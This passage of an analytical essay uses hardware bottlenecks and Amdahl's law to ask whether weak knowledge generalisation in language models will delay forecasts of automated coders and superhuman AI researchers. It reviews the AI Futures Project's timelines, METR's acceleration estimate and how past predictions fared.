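Here p is the share of the original running time that the improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes and 80% of it becomes 50 times faster. The improved part now takes 1.6 minutes and the rest still takes 20, so the whole job takes 21.6 minutes and is about 4.6 times faster. Even if the improved part took no time, the job would be only five times faster. Also doubling the speed of the remaining 20% would cut the total to 11.6 minutes, making the job about 8.6 times faster than it was originally.

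Language models also run into this kind of limit. Gholami and colleagues timed GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and BERT-Base, a Google model of about the same size, on the same processor. GPT-2 took much longer to process the same amount of text, although both models needed about the same number of calculations. This is because GPT-2 produces one token at a time and has to load its weights from memory again for each one, while BERT processes the whole text at once.

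According to Nvidia's published specifications, its H100 chip can carry out about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers but can read only about 3.3 trillion bytes per second from its main memory. When the chip generates text for a single user, it performs about two operations for each byte of weights it reads, a multiplication and an addition. Memory speed therefore limits it to about 6.6 trillion operations per second, a third of 1% of its peak. Companies avoid most of this waste by serving many users at once, so that the chip can use each weight it loads for all of them.

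Such workarounds make it risky to forecast a whole system from its slowest part. According to a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, the computing power used to train the largest models could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040 if memory bandwidth kept to its trend and developers refused to let the time training spends on moving data more than double. In that scenario, GPT-5 might arrive in 2040.

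OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The name doesn't show how much computing power went into the model, and the essay presented 2040 as one of several scenarios. The essay also described ways around the limit, such as FlashAttention, a method that accesses memory less often and tripled the training speed of GPT-2. The scenario was wrong about the date mainly because it assumed that the things engineers had most reason to change would stay the same.

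### Caches, search and written reasoning

Caches reduce the effect of slow memory without speeding it up. If main memory takes 100 cycles and the cache supplies the data in one cycle 99% of the time, Wulf and McKee's formula gives an average of two cycles. If memory falls further behind the processor and takes 1,000 cycles, the average rises to 11, and the cache has to supply the data 99.9% of the time to bring the average back to two.

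Designers used transistors, which were getting cheaper, to build better caches. According to Patterson, about 85% of the 211 million transistors on Intel's Itanium 2 were in its caches. Brooker (2012) writes that, for all but the biggest applications, caching has hidden the growing differences between storage capacity, bandwidth and latency. Someone who judged storage by how fast everyday programs ran would hardly have noticed that disk latency was lagging.

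Web search and chains of thought can do something similar for language models. Both use extra computing time to make up for a weakness in how the model uses its stored knowledge, without changing the weights.

But a cache is far more dependable. It returns an exact copy of the data, and if it doesn't have them, the processor fetches them from main memory, which is slower but just as accurate. Processors also save time by predicting which instructions will come next, and they always detect a wrong prediction and redo the work. A language model may find a page with wrong information when it searches, or reject the right name when it works through a list of candidates, without detecting the mistake. Amdahl's law doesn't account for such errors, because it assumes that a slow part eventually finishes its work correctly.

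Caches also depend on programs reusing data. The first time a program needs something, the cache usually doesn't have it. A question that connects two facts for the first time poses a similar problem for a model that searches, so search and written reasoning will probably hide weak knowledge generalisation best on familiar kinds of questions.

### What carries over to language models

In the hardware record, the performance of different components is correlated over time, because a computer from 2000 was better than one from 1980 in nearly every respect. The record doesn't show whether computers with unusually fast processors for their year also had unusually fast memory. In language models, coding and other abilities remain correlated after correcting for release date, and this correlation is therefore better evidence about models than anything in Patterson's data.

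Progress in different kinds of hardware also had common causes. Smaller transistors improved both processors and memory, and growing demand brought money into the whole industry. Spending is still a major cause. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval 36% to 66%). Dividing the first growth factor by the second suggests that spending has grown about 1.7-fold a year, which accounts for more than half of the growth in computing power on a logarithmic scale.

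Processor performance and memory bandwidth improved at different rates for decades, even though they shared common technology and buyers needed both. Shared causes therefore don't necessarily produce equal rates of improvement, and the hardware comparison can't justify using the trend in coding to predict the trend in knowledge generalisation. It also doesn't show that the two trends have diverged, because the parts of a computer differ from the abilities of a model in important ways.

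Engineers design and test processors and memory chips separately, and improving a processor does not change the memory chip. A language model's abilities all depend on the same weights, so training on one task can improve or worsen performance on another. Abilities could therefore improve at more similar rates than hardware components do, as when reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved programming. Their rates could also differ more than those of hardware components, if training on one skill overwrites another.

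Hardware engineers also know why memory latency improves slowly, and they can measure latency in nanoseconds. Researchers can only partly explain why language models fail at reversals, and they don't know whether the cause sets a lasting limit. They also have no common unit for comparing progress in knowledge generalisation with progress in coding.

Companies can make up for slow memory by buying more modules, which raises a computer's total bandwidth but doesn't reduce the time a single access takes. They can likewise run more copies of a model to answer more questions, but every copy has the same weights, so if one can't recall a fact in reverse, the others probably can't either.

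## What a separate, slower trend would mean for forecasts

Many forecasts of when AI will automate research or office work extrapolate from coding. If the work also needs an ability that lags behind coding, the forecast date should be later. How much later depends on whether that ability is only behind or is also improving more slowly.

### Three cases

Suppose a job requires coding and knowledge generalisation at the same level, and researchers had a common unit for measuring both. If coding needs five more doublings to reach that level and doubles every four months, it will take 20 months. Knowledge generalisation could follow the same curve as coding, follow that curve a year behind, or start at the same level as coding but double only once a year.

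| Case | Doublings needed | Months per doubling | Ready after | Still missing when coding is ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared curve | 5 | 4 | 20 months | Nothing |
| Fixed lag of a year | 8 | 4 | 32 months | 3 doublings |
| Slower rate | 5 | 12 | 60 months | 3.3 doublings |

AI can do the whole job only once it has both abilities. Counting from November 2026, it would reach that point in July 2028 if both abilities follow the same curve, in July 2029 if one trails the other by a fixed lag, and in November 2031 if one improves at the slower rate.

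When coding is ready, the lagging ability is about eight times below the required level and the slower one about ten times below, so they look almost the same. But the lagging ability needs another 12 months and the slower one another 40. A forecaster would need at least two comparisons to tell the two cases apart. If the comparisons were a year apart, the gap with coding would stay the same under a fixed lag and widen by a factor of four under the slower rate.

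The closest thing to a measured slow rate is Ward and colleagues' estimate of one doubling every 373 days for models that must answer without a chain of thought. At that rate, five doublings would take about five years, but the confidence interval runs from 27 months to nine and a half years.

A gap of about five doublings may already exist between benchmarks and real work. In company data that Naam analysed, AI completed research tasks 80% of the time if they took people around nine minutes at Google, or 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths predicted from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, or about five doublings. AI would reach today's benchmark level on real work in 20 months if it improved at the pace of coding, or in five years at one doubling a year.

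Part of this gap may come from whose time is measured. METR's task lengths are based on people new to a project, and Naam notes that experts in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. If they are ten times faster, the 33-fold gap shrinks to less than two doublings, which would take seven months at the faster rate or 21 at the slower one.

### From coding to general AI

The best-known forecasts based on coding come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. The group forecasts three milestones:

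- An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to fire all its human software engineers to do so.
- A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The group originally used METR's time horizons to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. It estimated how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) a model would need to reach a long enough horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that this method has huge weaknesses. Nobody knows which horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be, and people disagree about how much horizon growth will speed up.

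The group now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months until the automated coder = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an automated coder would provide, and d is the doubling time in months. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. With these values the formula gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which points to May 2028.

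That date depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 lies between the uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2 found in a METR study and the average answer of 4 in a survey of Anthropic's employees. Starting from 1.2 gives 33 months, and starting from 4 gives 13.

The group's third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But two of the methods measure coding and the third measures what customers pay for, so their agreement is weak evidence about other abilities.

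Getting from an automated coder to a superhuman researcher also takes research taste, the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments. The forecasting model gives research taste its own rate of improvement, so it can represent research taste lagging behind coding. Eli Lifland raised that rate in August because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. According to its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

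The model has no such separate rate for knowledge generalisation. It ties the ECI directly to effective compute, so it assumes that language models' general capability rises along a single scale. The forecasters themselves say the idea that one compute figure determines capability is increasingly fraught. They also used their own judgement to adjust the model's results. Lifland expected shortages of training data to delay the automated coder somewhat. Brendan Halstead thought that poor judgement of evidence or poor alignment with what people want might limit coding uplift. He lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%.

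### Forecasts since August 2026

Three months later the group moved its dates much earlier, mainly because METR had found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR estimated that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

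Based on several calculations, all the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August Kokotajlo had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%. Lifland's median was about 2030, by his account in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

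| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending employees' estimates of their own speedup | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research done at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

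Several of these results use the same METR report or the same company's data about itself, so they are less independent than they look. Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

METR's estimate is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of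 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The benchmarks behind the estimate mostly have clear answers, so they would hardly show an ability falling behind on other kinds of tasks. The report therefore supports an early date for the automated coder much better than it supports an early date for AI that surpasses experts at everything. If that more general AI needed one ability that was five doublings below the required level and doubled every year, it would arrive in late 2031 without a further speedup, even if the automated coder came in 2027.

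### Why forecasters disagree about the other abilities

In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander treats METR's time horizons as a guide to AI in general. He describes current AI as confused, short of initiative and prone to making things up. He adds that harder-to-measure abilities, such as AI's awareness of its own situation, seem to be improving about as fast as the horizons. That would mean a shared trend, though he presents the equal pace only as a subjective impression.

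AI researcher Andrew Ng describes model improvement differently in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. Developers who want a model to do well in a niche of healthcare or finance, he writes, have to find or generate data, clean it and rephrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build simulated environments where it practises a narrow set of tasks. People learn to do a far wider range of things from much less practice.

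If Ng is right, scores on a neglected ability might stay almost flat until a developer decided to work on it, then rise quickly, as ARC-AGI scores did. A forecaster would need to know who has a reason to pay for the data. Ng expected piecemeal work, along with the limited generalising that models do, to keep progress rapid. He gave no checkable timeline, but his remark that models struggle to use simple websites reliably is now out of date, since computer-use scores have risen a good deal.

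A related hypothesis borrows two terms from psychology. Crystallised intelligence is skill built up from experience, and fluid intelligence is the ability to work out something unfamiliar. The hypothesis is that training gives models a lot of crystallised intelligence but little fluid intelligence, so their abilities grow mostly where training data are plentiful or easy to generate. Coding and mathematics would improve faster than long, open-ended projects, because few examples of such projects exist.

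Chess is evidence against a strong version of this, because language models have become much better at it even though the number of chess games in their training text has probably not grown much. The hypothesis also fits knowledge generalisation imperfectly, because using a stored fact in a new way takes both kinds of intelligence. If the hypothesis is right, factual recall should improve before the ability to apply the facts. This is at least consistent with Calderon and colleagues' finding that the best models store many facts they can't recall without thinking first.

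Kaj Sotala gives examples in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, an essay from April 2025. He asked several models for the shortest solution to a sliding-tile puzzle. They moved tiles diagonally, which is illegal, and Claude 3.7 lost track of tiles. GPT-4.5 said the minimum was 30 moves, but an online solver found a 15-move solution. When Sotala instead began by asking Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm. He gave it the puzzle in the next message, and it wrote a program that found the 15-move solution. Claude had the knowledge it needed but did not apply it until Sotala asked about the general method.

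Sotala said that he would not change his mind at all if later models solved all his examples, because companies could train on them. That is a fair reason to distrust old examples, but it means that no result on them could count against his view. Only new, unpublished tasks could test it, as the Witness puzzles tested Claude Opus 5's lead on ARC-AGI-3.

### How the predictions turned out

In early 2025, Thane Ruthenis made the most checkable sceptical predictions in *A Bear Case*. He expected GPT-5 to be a smaller step than GPT-4.5, and later models to bring only minor conveniences and meaningless benchmark gains. He was partly right about GPT-5. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found no very large jumps that year. But progress on software tasks was faster than in 2024, with METR's time horizons doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185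 the year before.

Ruthenis also wrote that software agents break down once a code base becomes complex enough, and that models were still about as bad as GPT-3.5 at staying on course through long tasks. Mehta and colleagues' results on building whole software systems now contradict this.

Ruthenis doubted that longer chains of thought would solve mathematics and said that, if they did, his other predictions might no longer hold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (November 2026) that Claude and Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof goes well beyond the subtle improvements Ruthenis expected and is a reason to give his broader predictions less weight, although one proof does not amount to solving mathematics.

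His claim that reinforcement learning would not generalise much beyond easily checked fields has held up better. Mathematics is the easiest field to check, so even a spectacular proof is consistent with the claim. In the same newsletter, Mowshowitz calls AI remarkably bad at writing, which also fits the claim. But Mertens and colleagues found steady improvement on office tasks that only people could judge. Their study can't show whether training on code or mathematics caused that improvement.

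Forecasters who expected fast progress have been wrong in both directions. Greenblatt thought models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but they did not. A year later, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% during 2026, well below METR's estimate.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that this score mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres, while AI's boost to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated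 that the boost to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

Such a swing in nine months reflects both real acceleration and the difficulty of measuring research speed. The forecasters have been willing to change their minds. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some earlier sceptics have partly come round. But almost all of these revisions respond to evidence about software and AI research, and none of them tests whether an ability such as knowledge generalisation is keeping up.

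### Whether automated coding would speed up the rest

A slow trend might speed up, because companies could use automated coders to work on whatever was lagging. In the example with five doublings, the speedup would have to be large to close the gap. Making everything 1.7 times as fast would cut the wait for the slow ability from 60 months to 35, but it would also cut the wait for coding from 20 months to 12, so the slow ability would still take three times as long. If the speedup began only once coding was ready, the slow ability would still need 40 months of work at the old pace. Doubling the pace at that point would cut its total wait from 60 months to 40. For the slow ability to arrive within six months of coding, research on it would have to go almost seven times as fast.

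Anthropic's experience suggests that the boost so far is much smaller. According to The Indian Express, employees who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but the company's overall progress only about doubled. METR considered these self-reports very weak evidence. If they were accurate, Amdahl's law would imply that AI had sped up only about half of the work.

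Researchers also disagree about how much of the doubling AI caused. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the doubling. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments.

Some research on knowledge generalisation would suit an automated coder, because rewriting training text so that facts appear in both directions, running the training and checking the answers are all programming tasks. If it could do them cheaply, it might try thousands of variations on the methods that Chaudhry, Coda-Forno and their colleagues tested by hand.

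Judging whether an unexpected connection between two fields is worth pursuing is harder to automate, because no program can score the idea immediately. If good research depends on such connections, weak knowledge generalisation would slow the research meant to improve it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. P-Zero's results on research taste suggest that this could change soon, if skill on checkable tasks carries over to judging open-ended ideas. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but had little confidence in that finding.

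For now, it is reasonable to expect automated coding to shorten a lag but not remove it. A forecaster who assumes the lag will vanish as soon as AI can code needs evidence of a speedup several times larger than METR's, in abilities that METR's benchmarks hardly cover.

### Where tools can replace the missing ability

The lag might also stop mattering before anyone removes it. Claude never learned to solve Sotala's puzzle directly, but it could write a program that solved it. If tools and written reasoning make up for weak knowledge generalisation in the same way, the AI Futures milestones could still be reached on time, since they depend on what AI can get done, however it does it.

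But Claude needed Sotala's general question before it thought of writing a program. Tools should therefore work best in jobs where somebody else has already framed the problem. Maintaining software, checking a contract against a company's written rules and reconciling accounts are mostly jobs of this kind, so AI should improve at them roughly in step with coding.

Medical diagnosis can be different. A patient may see a skin specialist about a rash that is a side effect of a heart drug. The model may be able to state that side effect when asked about the drug, but the specialist might ask only about the skin and mention the drug only in a long list in the notes. Similarly, a scientific problem may give little hint of the knowledge needed to solve it when the solution comes from another field.

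Researchers could measure this difficulty with hints. They would give a model the patient's notes once as written and once with a suggestion to consider the patient's medicines. If the model solves a case only with the hint, it had the necessary knowledge but did not make the connection. For science, they could collect papers published after the model's training that solve a problem by combining two known results. They would first give the model the problem alone, then add the names of both results.

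Repeating the test on each new generation of models, with new cases every time, would give forecasters a trend. If hints stopped making a difference as coding improved, forecasters could reasonably use a single curve for both kinds of work. If hints kept mattering just as much while coding horizons doubled several times, forecasters could keep their date for an automated coder but would have to push back their date for AI that outperforms experts at everything.
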